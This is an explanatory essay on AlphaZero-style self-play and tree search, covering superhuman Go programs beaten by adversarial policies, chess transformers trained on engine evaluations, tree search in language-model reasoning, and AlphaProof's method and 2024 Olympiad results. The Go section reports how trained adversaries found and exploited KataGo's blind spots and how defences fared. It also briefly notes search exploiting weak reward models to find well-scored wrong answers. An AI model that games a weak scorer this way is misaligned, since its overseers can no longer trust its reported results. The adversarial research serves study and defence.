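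AlphaZero was clearly stronger, but its 52-point lead in the second match equals only about a year of progress at the average rate since 2006. The comparison is rough because frequent draws shrink rating gaps in chess. AlphaZero showed that a general method could catch up with decades of specialised work in one run, on hardware that earlier chess programmers did not have, but it did not move the best chess programs decades ahead in four hours.

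### What the loop needs

The self-play loop depends on several properties that Go, chess and shogi share, the first of which is exact rules. The search uses these rules thousands of times for every move it plays, to work out which moves are legal and what the board will look like after each one. A program learning to run a restaurant would have no exact rules for predicting how customers would respond to a new menu.

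Even in Go, the scoring needed some adjustment. Human players usually stop before the board is completely settled and agree on which stones are dead. A program in training can't rely on such an agreement, so DeepMind used the Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer score any final position.

The program must also be able to determine each game's result quickly and with certainty. AlphaZero's first chess run used 44 million games, and a person who spent one minute judging the winner of each would have needed more than 80 years. Errors in judging would also harm training, because the network would learn them and the next search would then favour moves that led to them.

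Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and can't tell from the results which moves were better. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a later experiment in which a new network with random weights had to learn to beat KataGo, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. Because the new network would almost always have lost to the full program, the researchers began with an early version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the network started to win. In self-play the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so researchers don't have to arrange a series of stronger opponents.

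Finally, the set of moves must be limited. AlphaZero's network gives a probability to each of 362 moves in Go, 4,672 in chess and 11,259 in shogi, though most of the chess and shogi moves are illegal in any given position. In training, the search made 800 passes per move. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so dividing the passes equally would give each move about three. The search therefore relies on the network's probabilities to focus on a few moves. AlphaProof faced a difficulty when it adopted the same training loop, because a line of a mathematical proof can be almost any text.

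### How superhuman Go programs lose

An opponent of equal strength has one drawback. It has the same blind spots as the learner, so neither side gets punished for them.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes networks, called adversaries, trained to find such blind spots in KataGo. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict replies, so it could look for positions that KataGo in particular would misplay.

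The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the adversary still had stray stones in KataGo's territory. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and under Tromp-Taylor rules KataGo got no points for that territory. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games, but a simple restriction on passing stopped it completely.

The researchers added that restriction and trained a second adversary, which found a deeper weakness. This adversary lets KataGo form a large ring of stones and then surrounds it. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until a move or so before it loses the ring. Against KataGo with 4,096 search passes per move, far more than it needs to be superhuman, the adversary won 97 per cent of games. With ten million passes, which take over an hour per move even on good home hardware, KataGo still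 lost 72 per cent of games. More search helped, but not enough to make up for the network's misjudgement of these positions.

The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned its strategy from its games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine handicap stones. Other players have since beaten several leading Go programs in the same way.

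These results violate the assumption behind Elo ratings that players can be ranked on a single scale. KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so no single ranking fits all of them. Grace's inference that AlphaGo had overtaken Ke Jie relies on such a scale, but it is still reasonable for ordinary play, where AlphaGo Master had beaten professionals 60–0. "Superhuman" in Go means better than humans in ordinary games, and a program that meets this standard can still make mistakes that a novice would avoid.

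In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games from positions with the dangerous ring of stones. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of its games against an improved KataGo that used 4,096 search passes per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others on later versions of KataGo. In the second, they ran nine rounds of training an adversary to find a new attack and then training KataGo against it. In the third, they replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained a new adversary against each defended program.

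| Defence | Search passes per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, KataGo of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, KataGo of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

Attackers still beat all of the defences, but the defences made attacks harder. One adversary, trained separately against the program from the nine rounds, won 81 per cent of its games when that program used 512 passes but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them once they were known.

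Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People see only slight differences between them and can stop them all about equally easily. The defended programs learned to handle the examples in their training without learning the general idea. Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or finding more efficient ways to produce many different attacks, so that training exposes more of a program's weaknesses before an opponent finds them.

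## Tree search added to language models, in chess and in text reasoning

Chess allows a fairly controlled comparison between the game systems and language models, because the rules stay the same while the player changes. AlphaZero learned chess through self-play and tree search. Since then, researchers have trained transformers, the type of network language models use, to play chess without search. They have also added tree search to such a network and tested general reasoning models, not designed for chess, on the game.

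Tree search made the networks hundreds of rating points stronger in chess, but it has given less reliable gains in ordinary text reasoning. In one text-reasoning experiment, a larger search produced fewer correct answers.

### A grandmaster without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations of the chess program Stockfish. They took 10 million human games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion training examples, each pairing a position and a move with Stockfish's estimate of the player's chance of winning.

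Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted centipawns into a percentage with the formula

chance of winning = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns)).

A one-pawn advantage gives a 59 per cent chance of winning, and a three-pawn advantage gives 75 per cent. The network learned to place each chance in one of 128 equal ranges. During a game it rates every legal move, about 30 in a typical position, without trying out any replies. It then plays the move with the highest expected chance of winning.

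The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people on Lichess in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so memorised positions can't explain its strength.

But the same network was rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest this is partly because people resign lost positions, whereas programs play on and sometimes escape. People and programs also rarely play each other on the site, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also punish the network's tactical mistakes more severely. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) gives the network a rating of 2682, based on games against Stockfish at eleven strength levels.

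The network also had help from Stockfish in finishing games. In a completely won position, it could rate many moves at almost 100 per cent and switch between plans without ever giving checkmate. When its five best moves all scored above 99 per cent and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, Stockfish chose among them.

Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method. Both programs played with 400 passes of tree search per move and also without search, when they only rated the position after each legal move.

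| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations | 2299 | Not tested |

Search added 478 Elo points to AlphaZero's rating and 440 to Leela's. The transformer was rated well above AlphaZero's network alone, but 171 points below AlphaZero with search.

### Why learning from an engine is not a new crossing

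The transformer doesn't search when it plays, but its training data came from search. Stockfish evaluated the training positions at 50 milliseconds per move, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days, or about 24 years, on one processor. Leela's networks also depend on search for training. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), one of them plays at grandmaster level with its policy alone, but it learned that policy from self-play with tree search.

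Chess programs had overtaken the best humans by 2006, and Stockfish is far stronger than the programs of that time, so the transformer had a superhuman teacher from the start. Its training shows how well a network can copy an expert program, but is little evidence of how quickly AI would reach human level in a field without such a program. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a paper on Leela's networks, likewise describes the work as distilling a search algorithm into a transformer.

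Ruoss and colleagues write that their method needs a strong source of evaluations, in this case Stockfish, and is unlikely to do much better than that source. Against other programs, the transformer was rated 2299, while Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move was rated 2713 on Lichess. The transformer's higher rating of 2895 came from games against humans, so it doesn't show that the transformer was stronger than Stockfish.

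Networks trained only on human games give some idea of how much the engine's evaluations contributed. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, trained networks of 50 million parameters on games from Lichess and then on the games of famous grandmasters. These networks scored about 0.6 points per game against Stockfish's weakest setting, rated around 1300. The smallest network trained by Ruoss and colleagues, with only 9 million parameters, was rated 2054 against programs on Lichess. The tests differ in several ways, but the gap is so large that the engine's evaluations probably account for much of it.

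### One model for the board, the moves and the values

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) added tree search to a similar network in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. Their main model has 2.7 billion parameters and the same design as Google's Gemini language models, but it learned only from written records of chess and three other board games, with values supplied by game engines. It can't hold a conversation, so it is a specialist system despite its design.

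The model replaces the separate program that a chess search normally needs to apply the rules. Given a position and a move as text, it writes out the new position, lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, and names the best one. It updated the board correctly in nearly every puzzle position and in 99.6 per cent of randomly generated positions that would never occur in a normal game.

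In what Schultz and colleagues call external search, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model at each new position. To examine a knight move, for example, the program has the model write out the board after the move and list the possible replies with their values. The search turns these values into a policy that gives most of the probability to the best few replies and a little to all the others. It takes the value of the best reply as the value of the position and uses it to update the earlier moves in the tree.

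If the search can't parse the model's output as a position, it gives that branch a value of minus infinity and never returns to it. This catches garbled output but wouldn't catch a well-formed description of the wrong position. The search works because the model rarely makes that mistake.

| Search passes per move | Estimated rating | Gain over no search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2923 | – |
| 100 | 2988 | 65 |
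| 250 | 3088 | 165 |
| 500 | 3131 | 208 |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 234 |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 286 |

Each doubling from 100 passes to 2,000 added about 50 points. The gain is smaller than AlphaZero's or Leela's, but frequent draws shrink rating gaps at this level, so search may have improved the moves more than the rating gain reflects. Schultz and colleagues also warn that the ratings are inaccurate. They based the ratings on Stockfish's blitz results, and their own search is too slow for blitz.

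On the same scale, the transformer from Ruoss and colleagues has a rating of 2926, nearly the same as that of the new model without search. Its ratings in different tests have been 2299, 2682, 2895 and 2926.

In internal search, the model writes the whole search tree within a single answer. Schultz and colleagues built trees from Stockfish's evaluations, turned them into text and trained the model to write similar trees. In one position, the model initially missed the only winning move but found it after writing out its three best moves and the positions that followed. Its playing strength rose steadily with the amount of text it wrote, up to trees four moves wide and two moves deep.

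Internal search looks a little like what a reasoning model does when it considers an idea, finds a problem and changes its mind. But the search trees consist almost entirely of moves and values, and training a model on wordier versions can make it worse. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) converted chess searches into ordinary sentences and trained a general language model on them. The model got worse when training focused on these examples. The researchers point out that the sentences contained few moves or values among many stock phrases. The model learned more from examples that gave only the best move or the best sequence of moves.

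### General reasoning models at the chessboard

In 2025, general reasoning models played chess badly. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark published in December, gave its strongest model, OpenAI's o3, a rating of about 758, only slightly above the average human player and far below master level. Earlier that year, o3 had won an exhibition between language models. Dionisopoulos and colleagues recall that the models there often made illegal moves or simple blunders.

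An older model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, had done better without reasoning. It predicts the next move in a written record of the game, and in tests by Ruoss and colleagues it had a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess. So the chess skill of language models has not risen steadily from one generation to the next.

By October 2026 the reasoning models had improved a great deal. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had three of them play 32 games each against eight chess programs of different strengths, and estimated the models' ratings on the Lichess scale.

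| Player | Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| Median FIDE master | 2470 |
| Median international master | 2560 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |

FIDE master is the lowest of the three titles in the table, and on these figures Gemini would score about 0.18 points per game against the median holder. Its main weakness is that it still makes many mistakes. In 11 per cent of ordinary positions, it chose a move that cut its expected score by at least a tenth compared with Stockfish's best move. At that rate, it would make about four such mistakes in a forty-move game.

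The ratings of 758 and 2201 come from different scales, so the difference of more than 1,400 points is not a reliable measure of the gain over the ten months between tests. Comparing the models with people is safer. The best model in the first test was near the average player, and the best in the second was about 270 points below the median FIDE master. That is still fast compared with the 49 years that chess programs took to cross the human range. However, the reasoning models were catching up in a game that other programs had already mastered, and they had not yet reached the top of the range.

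Bhaskar and colleagues also built a hybrid, QUEEN, from a small general language model and one of Leela's networks. Leela's network processes the position, and the language model uses the result to write an explanation and recommend a move. The training resembles AlphaZero's loop, with explanations in place of move probabilities:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It explains the positions that follow those moves.
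3. Another language model combines these explanations into a better explanation of the first position.
4. QUEEN trains on the combined explanation, so that it can later write something similar directly.

Seven rounds of this raised QUEEN's rating from 1782 to 2697, just below the median grandmaster. But QUEEN relied heavily on chess engines. When all three of the model's moves were mistakes, Stockfish supplied a better one, and the researchers also used Stockfish to reject combined explanations that led to worse moves. Without Leela's network, an early version had a rating of 514, the same as another model that lost all 32 of its games. So QUEEN's rise isn't a new crossing either, but it shows that a language model can learn from search when a reliable judge can correct its mistakes.

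### Why text is harder to search

The first problem for tree search in ordinary reasoning is the number of possible next steps. If a chess player has 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 27,000 possible sequences of three moves. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it can choose among 30,000 tokens at each step, there are 27 trillion possible sequences of three tokens, and three tokens may not complete a phrase.

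Researchers usually shrink the search tree by treating a longer piece of text as one step. The model writes a few possible next lines and the search chooses among them, so it can't find a good line that the model didn't write. Short steps make the tree very large, but long steps leave the search fewer points at which to change direction. *DeepSearch* (2025), a method that uses tree search during training, compares steps of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens and chooses 256, because longer steps made the search less likely to find a correct solution.

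The second problem is that a half-finished argument has no exact result. AlphaGo could judge an unfinished game by playing it out many times, because the rules always determined the winner. A model can also finish an argument many times, but if the problem is new, nobody may know which final answer is right. A wrong step may also lead to the right answer by luck, and a later step may repair an earlier one.

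The search therefore depends on a learned value, which is the third problem. Text varies far more than chess positions do, and two arguments can look almost the same even though only one is valid. Searching more can also do harm, by making it more likely that the search finds a bad line the value network overrates. Suppose the network gives an excellent score to one bad line of reasoning in a hundred. A search that examines five bad lines has about a 5 per cent chance of including one with an excellent score. If it examines 200, the chance is about 87 per cent. In chess, a few more moves will often expose such an error, because the player loses a piece or the game. In text, the search may reach the end of the argument and still have only the value network's score by which to judge the answer.

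### DeepSeek's abandoned tree search

DeepSeek met these problems while developing its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team followed the example of AlphaGo and AlphaZero. It broke answers into smaller parts so that a search could explore them step by step, and used a pre-trained value model to guide the search for answers to a collection of questions. It then trained both the language model and the value model on the answers the search found. The team planned to repeat this process, as in AlphaZero's training loop.

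The number of possible continuations was the first obstacle. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how R1 developed, adds that the search needed a limit on how far it could extend each point in the tree. This limit kept the search manageable but could leave the model stuck in a local optimum, an answer better than nearby alternatives but worse than others the search never reaches.

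The value model was the second obstacle. It guided every step, so its mistakes affected the whole search, and the team found it hard to train one that judged small steps accurately. DeepSeek concluded that tree search could improve a model's answers if it started with a good value model, but that getting a model to improve repeatedly through its own searches remained a major challenge.

Repeated improvement through tree search took AlphaZero from random play to superhuman chess in hours. DeepSeek could not reproduce this in text reasoning, so AlphaZero's training times are a poor guide to how fast a reasoning model could improve the same way.

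DeepSeek tried tree search early in R1's development and explained the difficulties it met, but did not prove that they can't be overcome. The team also found a simpler method that worked without a search tree. The model wrote complete answers, and fixed rules rewarded correct results and the required format. Dionisopoulos and colleagues count R1 among the first reasoning models with published training methods to come close to the best systems of the time.

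### When more search gives fewer correct answers

*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) tested an AlphaZero-style search on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, and Game24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

The researchers trained Llama2-7B, a fairly small language model from 2023, on worked solutions. They also trained a value network on up to 51 different attempts at each training problem. A finished attempt scored 1 if its answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the network learned to predict this score from the attempt's earlier lines. Each step of the search was one line of text.

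The standard search became less accurate when the budget rose from medium to large. The researchers' modified version, ReSCALE, kept improving.

| Search budget | GSM8K, standard | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game24, standard | Game24, ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the medium budget was 6,000 to 8,000 tokens per problem and the large budget was 16,000 to 18,000. The 3.1-point fall on GSM8K is much larger than the variation between search settings. The 1.4-point fall on Game24 is only slightly larger than that variation, so it is weaker evidence.

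Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the search trees behind wrong answers. The standard search had repeatedly returned to a few lines and hardly explored the others. Because it favours the most visited line when choosing the next step, an early preference for a bad line could decide the answer. A larger search budget made the imbalance worse.

ReSCALE divides its budget more evenly at the start. To select the first candidates, it adds random noise to the model's preferences, so that less likely lines have a chance too. It then eliminates half of the candidates in each round. With eight lines and 24 passes, it runs three rounds of eight passes each:

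- In the first round, each of the eight lines gets one pass, and the weaker four drop out.
- In the second, each of the remaining four gets two passes, and two more drop out.
- In the third, each of the last two gets four passes, and the better one wins.

In a separate test on GSM8K, ReSCALE reached 60.1 per cent. Its accuracy fell by 4.7 points without the elimination rounds and by 1.7 without the random noise. Much of the original failure therefore came from how the search distributed its passes, and ReSCALE fixed it without changing the language model or the value network. Extra search still improved accuracy only slightly. On GSM8K, moving from the medium to the large budget more than doubled the number of tokens but added half a point.

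As a simpler alternative, the researchers had the model write 32 complete answers and used the value network to choose one. This scored 53.4 per cent on GSM8K and 54.1 per cent in Game24. Tree search scored higher on both, and its lead in Game24 was about 30 percentage points with a similar number of tokens. The advantage may be larger in Game24 because a partial solution consists of a few remaining numbers, which are easier to judge than an unfinished written argument.

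Llama2-7B had no special training in reasoning, and it got more than 40 per cent of these school problems wrong at every budget in the table. Newer reasoning models can already try an idea and abandon it within a single answer, so they may have less to gain from adding tree search.

### Where tree search still helps

Tree search uses many more tokens than a single answer, so a fair test has to give other methods the same budget. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki, 2026) makes this comparison on the hardest problems in the MATH500 collection and on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. The table gives average results for Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, with budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens.

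| Method | MATH500, hardest problems | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 22.4% | 3.3% |
| Repeated complete answers | 42.7% | 4.8% |
| Standard tree search | 39.0% | 6.7% |
| Budget-guided tree search | 43.4% | 8.7% |

Standard tree search did worse than repeated answers on MATH500 and slightly better on the AIME, where it got about one more answer in fifty right. Miyamoto and colleagues then changed the search to account for the remaining token budget. Their version explores widely at first, then opens fewer new branches and concentrates on finishing the promising ones as the tokens run out. It gave the best average on both sets, but on MATH500 it beat repeated answers by less than a point.

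Even this comparison may favour tree search, because the budget counts only the tokens that the language model writes. It excludes the work of a second model, with seven billion parameters, that evaluates each step in the tree. Generating repeated complete answers requires fewer of these evaluations.

In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) conclude that tree search works best where a program can reliably check the final result, such as in mathematics with numerical answers or code with automatic tests. They report typical gains of 10 to 40 per cent over a model's single most likely answer. But that baseline is easy to beat. On the MATH500 test, repeated answers nearly doubled the model's accuracy without tree search.

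Wei and colleagues also describe cases where tree search wastes computation or does harm. On easy problems, it uses more computation but adds little accuracy. If checking each step takes a lot of computation, the search can't go very deep. If the reward model, which scores the steps, is only weakly related to correctness, the search finds answers that score well but are wrong. Tree search usually adds little to open-ended writing, which has no correct answer to check.

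Tree search can also help during training. The survey cites projects such as rStar-Math that repeatedly train a model on solutions found by search, so DeepSeek's failure doesn't show that AlphaZero's training loop fails for every kind of text. Those projects benefit from problems with known answers, but a correct final answer doesn't show that every step towards it is valid. Lean can check each step of a formal proof, and AlphaProof used it to give a language model's search a check almost as exact as the rules of Go.

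## AlphaProof: a language model trained by AlphaZero's method

Because Lean can check proofs, AlphaProof could apply AlphaZero's training loop to them, which makes it the closest link between the game systems and the hybrids. Thomas Hubert, Julian Schrittwieser, Aja Huang and David Silver all worked on AlphaGo or its successors before AlphaProof. Hubert and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in November 2025, sixteen months after AlphaProof helped earn a silver-medal score on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

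AlphaProof improved through search and practice, as AlphaZero did. But it also started from human text, imitated human proofs and practised on human problems. Google's language model Gemini helped at several points.

### Lean as a game for one player

People usually build a proof in Lean out of tactics, short commands that each change what is left to prove. Hubert and colleagues treat this as a single-player game. The state consists of the available facts and the remaining goals. A move is a tactic, which the language model writes as text. Lean runs the tactic and returns either the new state or an error. The game ends when no goals remain or the computing budget runs out.

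The goal is to prove that adding a whole number k to two whole numbers n and m doesn't change their order, so if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. One proof is by induction. The first step is to show that the claim holds when k is 0, and the second is to show that if it holds for one value of k, it also holds for the next.

| Tactic | Effect | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| Use induction on k | Splits the goal in two | A: n + 0 ≤ m + 0. B: n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1, given n + k ≤ m + k |
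| Apply n ≤ m | Proves A | B |
| Remove the 1 from both sides | Simplifies B | n + k ≤ m + k |
| Apply the fact given in B | Proves B | None |

Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. This proof has four tactics but scores −3, because AlphaProof values a split goal by the part that needs the most steps. After the induction step, A needs one tactic and B needs two, so the state has a value of

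min(−1, −2) = −2,

and the induction step brings the total to −3.

The rule encourages AlphaProof to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty. A proof with 21 tactics, including the split, scores −11 if the two parts take ten tactics each, but −20 if they take one and nineteen.

Splitting a goal into parts also gives the search something like an opponent. A chess program scores a position by the outcome of the opponent's best reply, and the search similarly scores a split goal by its hardest part.

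### The network and its search

AlphaProof's network is a transformer with three billion parameters. One part takes the state of the proof as input, and another part, the policy, generates tactics. A further output, the value, estimates how many steps the proof still needs.

The team first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, repeated roughly fifty times. They then trained it on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean. Each example paired a proof state with the tactic the human had used. The network also learned its first value estimates from the number of steps left in the proof at each state.

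AlphaGo's policy was trained on about 95 times as many human examples as AlphaProof's. Hubert and colleagues consider AlphaProof's earlier training on text essential for learning from so few proofs.

AlphaProof's network writes six tactics for each new state because the possible tactics, unlike the moves in AlphaZero's board games, cannot all be listed in advance. The search discards tactics that Lean rejects and merges those that lead to the same state.

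If the proof needs a tactic that isn't among those six, the search must ask for more. Hubert and colleagues allow another six whenever

batches so far ≤ 0.01 × visits^0.6.

A state therefore gets a second batch of tactics after about 2,150 visits and a third after about 6,840. Most states never get that many visits, so the search depends heavily on the first six tactics.

To choose its path, the search uses nearly the same formula as AlphaGo, which adds a bonus for less visited moves to the average result. AlphaProof turns the estimated number of steps left into a score:

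Q = 0.99^(steps left − 1).

One step from the end, the score is 1. Ten steps away it is 0.91, and a hundred steps away it is 0.37.

The policy influences the bonus much less than it did in AlphaGo. AlphaProof takes the 200th root of each probability, which turns 0.5 into 0.997 and 0.01 into 0.977. So once the six tactics are in the tree, the search gives them almost equal bonuses and relies on the value to tell them apart. The policy matters mainly because it determines which tactics enter the tree.

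When a goal splits into parts, the search concentrates on the part that looks hardest. This makes sense because proving the easier parts achieves nothing if the hardest part can't be proved.

AlphaProof also keeps a single tree for the whole attempt. AlphaZero has to choose a move after each search and can't take it back once its opponent has replied. AlphaProof has no opponent, so it can abandon a line of proof and return to any earlier state.

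### Eighty million practice problems

Every game of chess starts from the same position, so AlphaZero could generate all its practice by playing. AlphaProof needed statements to prove, and people had written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language.

The team therefore trained a version of Gemini to translate problems into Lean. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. The model then translated problems that experts had already translated, and AlphaProof tried to prove that the two versions were equivalent. When it succeeded, the team added the model's translation and reasoning to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

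Before the 2024 Olympiad, the model correctly translated 60 per cent of a sample of 50 past Olympiad problems at the first attempt. The rate was 81 per cent in algebra but only 33 per cent in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

The model produced some 80 million formal statements from about 1 million human-written problems. Many were mistranslations, but AlphaProof could still practise on them. Suppose the original problem is to prove that x² is never negative, but the model translates it as a statement that x² is always greater than 0. That statement is false when x is 0, so AlphaProof can learn by disproving it.

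Producing these statements took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is the work one of Google's AI chips does in a day). The main training took about 80,000, so preparing the problems used more computing than training on them.

### How AlphaProof practised

During training, a program called the matchmaker gives AlphaProof a statement and decides at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove it. The search continues until Lean accepts a proof or disproof, or the budget runs out. The budget starts at 250 search passes and rises by 17 per cent for each recent failure, up to 16,000.

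The matchmaker also helps keep training at a suitable difficulty, as an equally strong opponent does in self-play. It favours new statements and those AlphaProof proves only some of the time. Hubert and colleagues give these a weight of 1, compared with 0.1 for statements AlphaProof keeps failing to prove and 0.001 for those it has mastered. AlphaProof makes no further attempts at statements it has disproved.

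The network learned to predict the tactics in successful proofs and disproofs, and to estimate how many steps remained. The team discarded failed attempts. AlphaZero could learn from every game, because even a loss gave information about the value of the loser's positions. A failed proof attempt is harder to interpret, because the statement may be false or the proof may have needed more time.

Human proofs remained part of the training throughout. One in ten examples came from Mathlib.

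AlphaProof's main training was equivalent to running 4,000 TPUs for twenty days, or 80,000 TPU-days. AlphaZero's self-play took about 1,900 TPU-days for chess and 65,000 for the longer of its two Go runs, on much older and slower chips. AlphaProof therefore used far more computation, even without counting the translations or the initial training on text.

As training continued, AlphaProof needed less search for the same results. The final version solved about 30 per cent of past Olympiad problems with 300 search passes per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that rate even with far more search.

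### Training for a single problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning, in which it trains on variants of the one problem it has to solve. The process has four steps:

1. Gemini writes variants of the problem, guided by examples from a collection of 791 problem-and-variant pairs. They include special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. Another program makes small changes to the problem's assumptions or goals.
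2. Promising variants serve as starting points for more, over as many as fifteen rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem.
3. A copy of AlphaProof practises on the variants and the original problem with the same training loop as before.
4. Training on the problem stops when AlphaProof proves the original.

Problem 2 of the 2024 Olympiad shows how a variant might help. The task is to find all positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n increases. A simpler variant would set b to 1. The divisor is then a + 1 when n is odd and 1 or 2 when n is even, so it can stop changing only if a is 1. Proving this gives the network practice with the kind of divisibility argument the full problem requires.

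A Go program could do something similar by pausing before a difficult move and playing thousands of practice games from slight variations of the position. The days AlphaProof spends on a problem are therefore partly training time, although they count as time spent solving it.

### How the results grew with computing power

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past Olympiad problems that experts had translated into Lean. They excluded geometry problems because Mathlib lacked many of the concepts needed to state them. They also tested it on 189 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America.

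| Computing per problem | Olympiad, all | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 33.2% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 43.7% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with test-time training | 53.9% | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with test-time training | 58.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 56.1% |

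AlphaProof was much stronger than earlier provers even with little search. It solved 27.9 per cent of the Putnam problems using two TPU-minutes per problem, while the best other system in the comparison solved 5.3 per cent.

Further gains required enormous amounts of computing. From the first row to the last, the budget grows 360,000-fold, but the overall Olympiad solve rate doesn't quite double. Each doubling of the budget added between 1.2 and 1.5 percentage points. At 500 TPU-days per problem, testing AlphaProof on all 258 problems took about 129,000 TPU-days, more than its main training used.

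Combinatorics remained difficult for AlphaProof at every compute budget. It solved more algebra problems in two TPU-minutes than combinatorics problems in 500 TPU-days, so a lack of compute can't be the only obstacle.

The network may also have seen the answers to past problems. The team kept all Lean code out of the first training and removed from the later practice set any problems that closely resembled the tests. But the general text may still have included discussions of old Olympiad problems, whereas the 2024 contest's problems were new.

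### The 2024 Olympiad

The team stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the organisers released the problems.

| Problem | Subject | Solved by | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | – | – |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | – | – |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |

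Each solution earned the full seven points, for a total of 28 out of 42. The gold-medal threshold was 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. Only five contestants solved Problem 6.

Humans translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean. Hubert and colleagues consulted the two mathematicians who would mark the proofs, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, who mainly cared whether the system could solve the problems, not whether it could translate them. In a side experiment, the team's translation model also successfully translated Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved, so the human translations were probably not essential to the score.

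Four of the five problems asked contestants to find an answer before proving it. Gemini proposed 500 answers to each, and the correct one was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each proposal. It eliminated 99 per cent of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98 per cent of those to Problem 2, but only 7 per cent of those to Problem 6.

Problem 6 concerns functions that turn one rational number, such as a fraction, into another. According to Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, the function f must satisfy at least one of these equations for every x and y:

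f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

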